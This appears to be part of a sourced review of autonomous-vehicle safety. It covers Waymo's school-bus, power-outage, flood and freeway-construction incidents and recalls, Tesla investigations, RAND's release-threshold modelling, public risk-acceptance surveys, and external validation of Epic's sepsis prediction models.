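Waymo's failures at school buses had more than one cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A driverless Waymo approached from a side street and stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million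 miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the behaviour to an existing feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and to a change in the software that predicts what other road users intend to do, made in a release dated 20 August. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could be wrongly identified as blocking the bus and drive on to make room. The existing feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

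Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault but no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But the Austin school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

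The district had asked Waymo to stop operating in its area while children were getting on and off buses. A district spokesperson told CBS News that the company refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Asked about the federal investigation, Waymo cited its overall safety record, including a fivefold reduction in injury crashes. That record does not show whether its cars stop for school buses. In a letter quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the district described a Waymo that drove past a bus when a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

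In a later incident, a remote worker made the mistake. On 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had correctly stopped and asked, so a better bus detector alone would not have prevented this. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB is also investigating an incident in Austin on 25 March.

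On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

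The repair may have helped even if most incidents happened after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks and the period since then is much longer. For example, a hypothetical fleet might have 10 incidents in the nine weeks before a repair and 15 in the 35 school weeks after it. Although 60% of the incidents would come after the repair, the weekly rate would fall from 1.1 to 0.4. Children would still be at risk, but less often than before the repair.

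### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo had about 1,000 cars there. It suspended service that evening and resumed the next afternoon.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. A car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that its choice is safe. A Waymo statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some had to wait.

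*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, though one car could account for several. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars also blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one that caused the outage. Some robotaxis blocked others, so workers might have needed to free them in a particular order.

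A small increase in requests can overwhelm remote workers. For example, workers who can answer 20 requests a minute can keep up with 18, but if 22 arrive each minute, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, a new request waits six minutes, during which the car may be blocking an intersection. Waymo's emergency hotline also slowed down, and one response to the city took almost an hour.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A test of a single car at a dark signal would not have revealed the problem, because waiting for confirmation is a reasonable precaution for one car but can block a city when hundreds of cars do it at once.

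Waymo says it can now send an instruction to the whole fleet during a regional power cut, so that cars do not need remote help at dark signals. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a check that the company had considered useful. The change has not been publicly tested in a power cut of similar size. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders cannot estimate how large a surge in requests the workers could now handle.

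### Flooded streets

In the San Antonio flood, no fallback stopped the car. Waymo's first repair only restricted where and when its cars could drive. NHTSA (2026) noted in its acknowledgement of the recall that the company still had to describe a final remedy.

In May, a month after the restrictions took effect, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The company then suspended service in six cities in Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Waymo had thought it could solve the problem without interrupting service.

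The Atlanta cars may have encountered water that the forecasts and maps did not show, or water on a slower street, since the restrictions covered only faster roads. In either case, the cars themselves had to recognise the danger and stop in time.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. According to its recall report to NHTSA, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

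Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, told CBS News that his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights and that police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood, so in this account its fallback response came only after it had driven through the danger.

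Waymo again restricted freeway driving, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles for a software update. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other freeway hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote workers more ways to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated all vehicles capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Some news reports date the return to July.

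On 5 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280. The officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

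The June update had also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but according to Waymo's report, only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. That improvement might therefore not have helped a car that detected no construction zone around a traffic break. Waymo has not published a cause for either November incident.

California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways on 11 November. In a statement quoted in MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions in an incident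 on Route 101. It also suspended driverless freeway service in its other markets.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

Driver assistance adds another difficulty, because the system has to detect when its view of the road is too poor and warn the driver in time. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 driver-assistance system despite its name, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

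In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then the case covered about 3.2 million vehicles. Investigators were concerned that the software could fail to detect poor camera visibility, or warn the driver only just before a crash. Drivers in the experiments on takeover requests usually had several seconds to take over. The agency has not yet concluded that the system has a defect.

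An earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot led to a recall of about 2 million cars in December 2023, which added more checks on the driver's attention. NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024 because crashes continued. The agency is also investigating Avride, which supplies automated cars to Uber. The Dallas Observer reports 16 Avride crashes in Austin and Dallas, all with a human monitor in the car. These crashes show that monitors don't prevent every crash, but the count doesn't include the crashes they did prevent.

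### One defect in many cars

The construction zone incidents show how a shared fault causes failures to cluster. Waymo and the DMV have given dates for 16 entries into freeway construction zones, all of which happened on just four days.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars that entered |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 |
| 5 November | US Route 101 near Burlingame | 3 |

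Because the cars share software, an analyst should not treat these entries as 16 independent events. The random error in a count of 16 independent events is about 25%. If each day's entries have a common cause, the evidence is closer to four events, and the error is about 50%.

Failures that occur close together can also cause different harm from isolated ones. If a car misreads a line of cones, the next Waymo may arrive a minute later and make the same mistake while the workers are still dealing with the first. A company can reduce this risk by alerting the rest of the fleet as soon as one car enters a closure, but only if someone or something notices the first mistake and the alert reaches the next car before it gets there.

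The power cut caused a different kind of shared failure. The cars depended on the same limited group of remote workers, so they could fail together without all having a defect. Better driving software would reduce the number of requests for help, but the company would also need enough workers to handle many requests at once.

### Repairs that did not hold

In all three Waymo recalls, further failures followed the first repair.

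| Failure | Vehicles in the recall | Repair complete | Next known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | 17 November 2025 | Later in November 2025 |
| Driving into floodwater | 3,791 | 20 April 2026, interim restrictions only | May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 29 June 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

The vehicle counts come from Waymo's reports to NHTSA, and news articles often round them. Many cars were probably recalled more than once, so adding the counts would greatly overstate the number of cars involved.

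A repair can fail because it corrects only one of several causes of a behaviour. Waymo's school bus correction stopped the software from prioritising moving out of the bus's way, but it could not stop a remote worker from giving a wrong answer. A regulator who wants to know whether children are safer therefore has to count all illegal passes, while an engineer checking the correction needs to separate them by cause.

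It is also hard to tell from a few incidents whether a repair has worked. Cars entered construction zones on three known dates in the roughly six months of freeway service before the June recall, and on one in the four and a half months after service resumed. If the cars drove about as much in both periods and the repair had no effect, the second period would still have one such date or none about a third of the time. The drop from three to one is weak evidence of improvement, but a single entry with workers present shows that the danger remains.

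Engineers can get more evidence by staging closures with different signs, cones and lighting. But a repair tuned to the closures that caused the recall may fail on a new layout. A better test would include layouts that the repair team has never seen, chosen by someone outside the team.

### Danger without a crash

A crash rate would leave out almost all of the Waymo failures described here, from the cars that illegally passed school buses to the ambulance that waited 40 minutes during the power cut. In March 2026, a Waymo also blocked an ambulance in Austin near the scene of a mass shooting, according to video described by the Dallas Observer.

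Overall crash rates can improve while a serious danger continues. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports the ban and the newspaper's own finding that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. The ban is consistent with this finding because the DMV was concerned about road workers in a small number of places.

A near miss is harder to evaluate than an injury. A car that enters a closed lane at 15 mph, 200 metres from the nearest worker, is less dangerous than one that passes within a metre at 60 mph, but each counts as one incident. Waymo's recall report does not give the cars' speeds or their distances from workers. Regulators could ask for both after each incident to judge the danger without waiting for someone to be hurt.

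### What investigations leave out

The case reports almost never include the number of times a car handled the same condition correctly. Austin's school district counted 20 citations for passing school buses by 1 December 2025. That would be a failure rate of 1% if Waymos had encountered 2,000 stopped buses there, or 0.1% if they had encountered 20,000. Waymo could probably find the number of encounters in its logs, but it has not published it. The count of 7,000 dark signals is an exception, but it does not show how many of the crossings involved a long wait.

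Reporting is also uneven. The Austin bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, so the district could document violations that might go unnoticed elsewhere. Austin also publishes a dashboard of incidents with automated vehicles, while Dallas had nothing similar as of a May report in the Dallas Observer. A city may report more incidents only because it keeps better records. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the recall query, reports that NHTSA marked its total count of school bus incidents as confidential.

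Investigations also tend to begin with incidents that somebody filmed or reported. After the first school bus video, people in Austin and Atlanta had more reason to look for similar incidents, so a rise in reports could partly reflect closer attention. Reports can also undercount incidents on a freeway at night, where few people may notice a car entering a closed lane.

The comparison with human drivers is missing too. On the morning when the remote worker answered "No", five other vehicles passed the Austin bus, four while the Waymo was waiting and one following it. Most of the other vehicles that the NTSB describes at the scene broke the same law, but a report about the Waymo alone would suggest that a human driver would have done better.

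That does not excuse the Waymo, and one bus stop is not enough evidence to tell which kind of driver is safer. A fair comparison would need to include how many human drivers and how many Waymos stopped for school buses, and how many of each passed them. Stop-arm cameras mainly record violators, so the district would have to count the vehicles that stopped.

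## How safe is safe enough to start: models of delay and surveys of the public

Investigators can find a dangerous fault in a car, but they cannot tell a regulator how safe it must be before release. To study that question, policy researchers have modelled how many people would die on the roads while a country waits for better cars, and psychologists have asked the public what risk they would accept. The modelling results support releasing cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, but most people surveyed want much safer ones.

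### RAND's model of early and late release

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They examined 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly the cars improve, how soon people adopt them and how much people drive.

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) reports that, in nearly all conditions, introducing the cars at the 10% threshold saved more lives over 15 years than waiting did. Over 30 years, waiting never led to fewer deaths, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives two examples for the United States.

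| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| When the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Users of the model choose these inputs themselves. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of the driverless-vehicle maker Nuro and said that he had no influence on the report.

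### Why early release wins

In a model like this, the number of lives saved is roughly

$$L = \sum_t D_t \, s_t \, b_t$$

where $D_t$ is the number of road deaths there would be in year $t$ without automated cars, $s_t$ is the share of miles that automated cars drive, and $b_t$ is how much safer they are than human drivers. A simplified calculation, with 40,000 deaths every year and with adoption and safety both rising in straight lines, gives 840,000 lives saved by early release and 432,000 by waiting. RAND's totals are higher, partly because it assumes that people will travel more, but the ratio is almost the same. Changing the assumptions one or two at a time shows which of them matter.

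| Assumptions in the simplified calculation | Lives saved by early release | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's two examples | 840,000 | 432,000 |
| Cars released early never become more than 50% safer | 468,000 | 432,000 |
| Waiting takes only until 2035 | 840,000 | 576,000 |
| Waiting takes only until 2035, and adoption then takes 10 years | 840,000 | 864,000 |
| Cars released early are at first twice as dangerous as human drivers | 807,000 | 432,000 |

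Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved before 2035, while the early cars are still improving. Nearly all of the benefit comes later, because early release means more people are already using the cars when they become very safe. Waiting saves more lives only if people then switch to self-driving cars extremely quickly.

In the last row, a car twice as dangerous as a human driver would cause about 8,300 extra deaths in its first eight years, but releasing it still gives a net benefit in the model because the later benefit is so large. Most people would object to killing thousands of road users to improve a product. A release threshold therefore cannot easily be based on the model alone, and the requirement of a positive risk balance has to come from a separate moral judgement.

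Kalra and Groves also assume that cars improve faster if they drive more miles. That is plausible, but Waymo's experience suggests that a small fleet can provide enough miles. Waymo drives less than 0.01% of all US miles and already reports far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. If a company can learn that much from a few thousand cars, a regulator can delay mass adoption without delaying most of the learning.

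### A backlash after an early crash

A bad crash could turn the public against self-driving cars and delay them for years. Kalra accepts this objection to early deployment. She told RAND that a major backlash could cause the greatest loss of life over time, and that the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. That compromise rests on her judgement about how people would react, because in the model's results waiting never saved more lives in the long term.

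Suppose, in the simplified calculation, that backlash to a crash in 2025 leads to a 20-year ban, after which nearly perfect cars return and take 40 years to reach 80% of miles driven. Early release then saves about 228,000 lives instead of 840,000. It is still the better choice on average unless the chance of such a ban is more than about two in three.

The evidence so far suggests milder reactions. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites American Automobile Association (AAA) polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in an automated car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, shortly after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports a later AAA survey that put the share at about six in ten. Cruise never resumed driverless service after its 2023 crash, but Waymo went on expanding. Each crash had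 one victim, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to a fault that killed dozens in a day.

### Extra travel, buses and other ways to save lives

Safer cars can still lead to more deaths if people travel much further in them. Streetsblog California's *UCLA Researchers Who Examined the Systemic Impact of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a study of Southern California in which a survey suggested that people would take more car trips and drive more miles. An 11% increase in driving would cancel the benefit of a car that is 10% safer, while driving would have to quadruple to cancel the benefit of one that is 75% safer.

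Some of the new passengers would otherwise have taken a safer bus or train. Suppose a bus has a tenth of a human-driven car's risk. An automated car that is 10% safer than a human driver then increases total harm if more than about 11% of its miles replace bus travel. For a car that is 75% safer, the figure is 83%. A regulator who requires only a 10% improvement therefore needs to know much more about who will use the cars.

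The loss of passengers can also make public transport worse for those who stay. In a model by Naumov and colleagues, described by MIT Sloan, fare revenue falls as riders leave, the service deteriorates, and more people switch to cars. The researchers' remedies include road pricing and taxes on miles travelled. These charges answer the objection well if a city actually introduces them. RAND's model lets users set how much automated cars increase travel, so they can check how much its results depend on that assumption.

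Other safety measures might save the same lives for less money. *The Road to Zero*, RAND's plan for US road safety up to 2050, includes automatic braking, roads designed for lower speeds and better trauma care, all of which reduce deaths. It also includes highly automated vehicles, so RAND does not treat the other measures as alternatives to them. A country can adopt them all, but its budget is limited, and a model that counts only lives cannot show where extra money would do the most good.

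These measures also affect the threshold. If they make human driving 20% safer, an automated car that was 10% safer than the old average becomes 12.5% more dangerous than the new average, so a regulator would have to keep updating the human benchmark.

### What risk people say they would accept

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) inferred a threshold from people's answers without asking them to name one. Interviewers approached people in parks, shopping malls and other public places in Tianjin, China, and the researchers analysed 499 responses. They randomly assigned each person to questions about either human-driven or self-driving cars. Each question described a level of risk, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and offered four answers from "never accept" to "fully accept".

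The researchers then fitted a curve showing how acceptance falls as deaths become more frequent. Half of the respondents accepted one death a year per 480,000 people from human-driven cars, but only one per 2 million from self-driving cars. Across different levels of acceptance, people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. The Society for Risk Analysis used the lower figure in the title of its press release, *Self-driving Cars Must Reduce Traffic Fatalities by at least 75%* (2018).

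Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the results.

| How many times as safe self-driving cars should be | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injuries | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Deaths | 4.7 | 5.5 |

People's answers about human driving show that these numbers shouldn't be read too literally. China's road death rate was about 90 times the rate that half of the Chinese respondents accepted from human drivers, and South Korea's was about eight times the rate that half of the respondents there accepted. Yet people in both countries keep using cars. The ratio between the accepted rates for self-driving and human-driven cars is probably more reliable than either rate, because both groups answered the same questions, but many people find it difficult to judge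 such small numbers.

As a check, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 120 young South Koreans to imagine a self-driving taxi five times as safe as a human-driven one. The participants found its risk about as acceptable as a separate group found the risk of a human-driven taxi (4.61 against 4.62 on a ten-point scale), but they reported more fear of the self-driving taxi.

In the United States, Shariff and colleagues asked people how much safer than the average driver a self-driving ride-share car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% of respondents said they would ride in one that was 10% safer, the level at which RAND's early-release scenario begins. The researchers also asked what share of crashes would be eliminated if everyone drove as the respondent did, and the median answer was 66%. People who thought they were safer drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer too.

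Most people can be better than the average driver if a few terrible drivers cause a large share of the crashes. But in a second survey the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers, and half of all drivers cannot be in the safest quarter. In a third study, the researchers told some participants that people tend to overrate themselves. On average, these participants rated themselves about 12 percentage points lower than the others did, and they were also less demanding of human drivers. Their demands on self-driving cars did not change detectably, so overconfidence cannot fully explain those demands.

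### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys mostly ask whether people feel comfortable with driverless cars, which is easier to answer than how many deaths they would accept. Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports a 2026 YouGov survey of eight countries, in which 43% of people in Singapore said they would feel comfortable riding in a self-driving car, compared with 39% in Poland, 31% in the United States, 26% in France and Germany, and 20% in Britain.

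Cox Automotive came closer to asking for a threshold in a survey of Americans. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 64% would want the car to be "significantly safer" than a human driver, which it lists among the reasons for hesitation. The survey did not define "significantly", so respondents could have meant 30% fewer crashes or 90% fewer.

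People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more positive about them. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 40% of riders would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Enthusiasts are probably more likely to try one, and the comfortable riders make up only 2% of all adults, so the gap could exist even if the rides had changed nobody's mind. Cox partly avoided this problem by asking riders how their opinion had changed, and 83% said it had improved. But about one in five of Cox's respondents had ridden in a robotaxi, four times Pew's figure, so its sample may not be typical of the country.

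Public opinion does not always improve as self-driving cars become more common. Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis and private cars over those years, but more comfortable with automated subways and trains.

Some of the opposition is about jobs rather than crashes. In the YouGov survey, more than 60% of British respondents expected driverless vehicles to harm employment. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 Americans, about 85% of whom expected job losses. A safer car would not remove that objection, so a regulator should not assume that everyone who rejects the cars is asking for a lower crash rate.

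### Which reasons justify a stricter threshold

Sober, attentive drivers have reason to worry about giving up control, since they might take on extra risk by switching to a machine only slightly safer than the average driver. This justifies letting people choose whether to ride, but it is a weak reason to keep the machine from drunk or exhausted drivers, who would benefit from it. Loss of control also cannot fully explain public concern about self-driving cars, because passengers have no more control over an automated train than over a robotaxi.

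The difficulty of assigning blame is a reason for clear liability rules. A court can punish a human driver who kills someone, but a company may be able to argue that no particular person was at fault. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* reports that 72% to 79% of people surveyed in three Texas cities wanted mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions. The poll came from a group that campaigns for safer automated vehicles, so its figures warrant some caution. Fines and compensation can address the concern about blame without lowering the number of crashes considered acceptable.

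Liu, Wang and Vincent asked students in China and South Korea about taxis with equal safety records. Students asked about a self-driving taxi felt more fear, trusted it less and were less willing to accept its risk than those asked about a taxi with a human driver. Fear helped to explain why they did not want to ride, but only the lack of trust explained why they found the risk less acceptable. The researchers inferred these explanations from correlations within the surveys, so the evidence about causes is only suggestive.

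If delaying self-driving cars means more people die in ordinary crashes, fear of a new technology is a poor reason to delay. The risk of a catastrophe is a better reason, because a shared failure can affect a whole fleet at once.

People also react badly when a safety device causes harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Regulators who followed that preference for cars would accept many extra deaths from human error to avoid a few from machines. Regulators still have a reason to stop companies from promising near-perfect safety, because such promises make people react worse to a crash.

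Human drivers already impose a larger risk on pedestrians and cyclists than self-driving cars would, if the cars really are safer. This weakens what seems to be the best case for a strict threshold, that these groups have not agreed to share the road with a machine. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) notes that most studies ask how risky people find the machine and ignore how risky they find human drivers. It cites a 2018 survey by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Imposed risk justifies a rule that no group should become worse off, which is different from requiring the average to improve by 75%.

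The strongest reason for a stricter threshold is that the safety estimate may be wrong. If a regulator believes a car is 10% safer than human drivers, but its true risk is 12% higher than estimated, the car is more dangerous than human drivers. If the regulator believes it is 75% safer, the true risk could be almost four times the estimate and the car would still be safer than human drivers. The students who distrusted a self-driving taxi with an average safety record may partly have doubted that anyone could know its record.

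### An expert panel

Dubljević, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 19 experts from different disciplines to compare four policies:

- no automated vehicles on public roads
- automated vehicles without regulation, with companies driving their introduction
- regulated vehicles that either individuals or fleet operators can own
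- regulated vehicles that only fleet operators can own

The experts assessed how significant 13 possible harms and eight possible benefits would be under each policy. The researchers combined these opinions using multi-criteria decision analysis, a way to compare options on many considerations at once. They concluded that both forms of regulated introduction were less likely to cause harm than a ban or an unregulated release.

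The panel could consider effects that RAND's death count leaves out. However, its conclusions are expert opinions about the future, and they depend on which harms and benefits the researchers listed. The panel also did not set a crash rate at which release becomes acceptable. Its finding that regulation matters more than a simple yes or no to release is compatible with a 10% or a 75% threshold.

### Where the models and the surveys clash

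The conflict is smaller if we separate permission to sell rides from willingness to take them. Someone who will ride only in a car that is 75% safer can wait while others use one that is 10% safer. Shariff and colleagues asked people about riding, so their survey predicts slow adoption more directly than it supports a ban. Other road users cannot opt out, however. Respondents in Tianjin were asked about deaths in the whole population, so that survey is more relevant to deciding whether to license the cars.

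Liu, Wang and Vincent argue from their results against a 10% threshold, which they think could lead to a backlash. They also concede that requiring cars to be four to five times as safe could keep them from getting the driving experience they need to become that safe. Like Kalra, they recommend a middle ground, and they do not intend their figures for immediate use in regulation.

Both the models and the surveys assume that the car's safety is known. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has passed a safety threshold. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for test mileage, a car 10% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 51 billion miles before deaths alone could show that it is safer. Waymo would need about 245 years to cover that distance at 4 million miles a week. A regulator therefore cannot use death counts to enforce a 10% threshold for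 deaths before release.

For Waymo on ordinary city streets, the choice of threshold may already matter less than it did in 2017. The company reports an 82% reduction in injury crashes, which exceeds Liu, Yang and Xu's threshold of 75%, but their threshold was for deaths, on which there is still too little evidence. The choice still matters for new companies, and for conditions in which even an experienced company has driven very little.

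Experience with self-driving cars may raise or lower the level of safety people demand. Familiarity could make them less afraid, but a few years of reliable service could also make any failure seem less excusable. Researchers could learn more by asking the same people for their thresholds before and after they ride in one, and again after a well-publicised crash.

Researchers could also ask about uneven safety. RAND's examples use a single figure for how much safer the cars are in any given year, and Shariff and colleagues asked for a single percentage. A regulator can't learn from either whether people would accept a car that is 80% safer on average but ten times as dangerous as a human driver near road works.

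## Results from medicine, weather forecasting and software agents

Like self-driving cars, other machines can do well on average but fail badly in particular conditions, and for some of them the evidence is better. Hospitals keep a record of every patient, and weather researchers can retrain a model without some of its historical data.

### A sepsis alert in another hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018, the medical records software company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

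In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 patient stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic, the model's developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

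The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), though it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 stays with an alert. Those 183 patients are the best guide to the model's benefit, because an alert is most useful when doctors have missed the illness.

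The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures has more than one cause. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), explains that Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after a doctor had acted. Waymo's results in San Francisco similarly depend on the choice of human benchmark.

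The model's performance also varies by hospital. When researchers later tested the same model in four health systems, using a single definition of sepsis, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

In 2020, COVID-19 created conditions that nobody had foreseen when Epic released the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, but alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The fall in patient numbers could explain a rise to only about 14%, even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert. The remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the researchers did not measure accuracy. The University of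 Michigan paused the alerts after complaints from nurses, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. It did better than the first version in all four, with accuracy close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported.

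| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. A hospital therefore has to test the model on its own patients, much as a company has to test its cars in a new city. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

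The second version also has something like an operational design domain. Epic advises against using its scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the share of cases the model catches there from 60% to about 42%. That count is harsh, because the study's definition of sepsis requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so doctors were probably already treating many of these patients.

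Easy cases can raise a hospital model's average score, just as easy miles can raise a self-driving car's. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the second version of a sepsis model, which ran at nine Massachusetts hospitals without clinicians seeing its scores. Its overall AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train it. But 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who made up about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. Under two other standard definitions, the overall AUC was 0.85 and 0.94.

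The unit of exposure also matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from three hospitals near Boston, compares scoring the same model per patient and per prediction.

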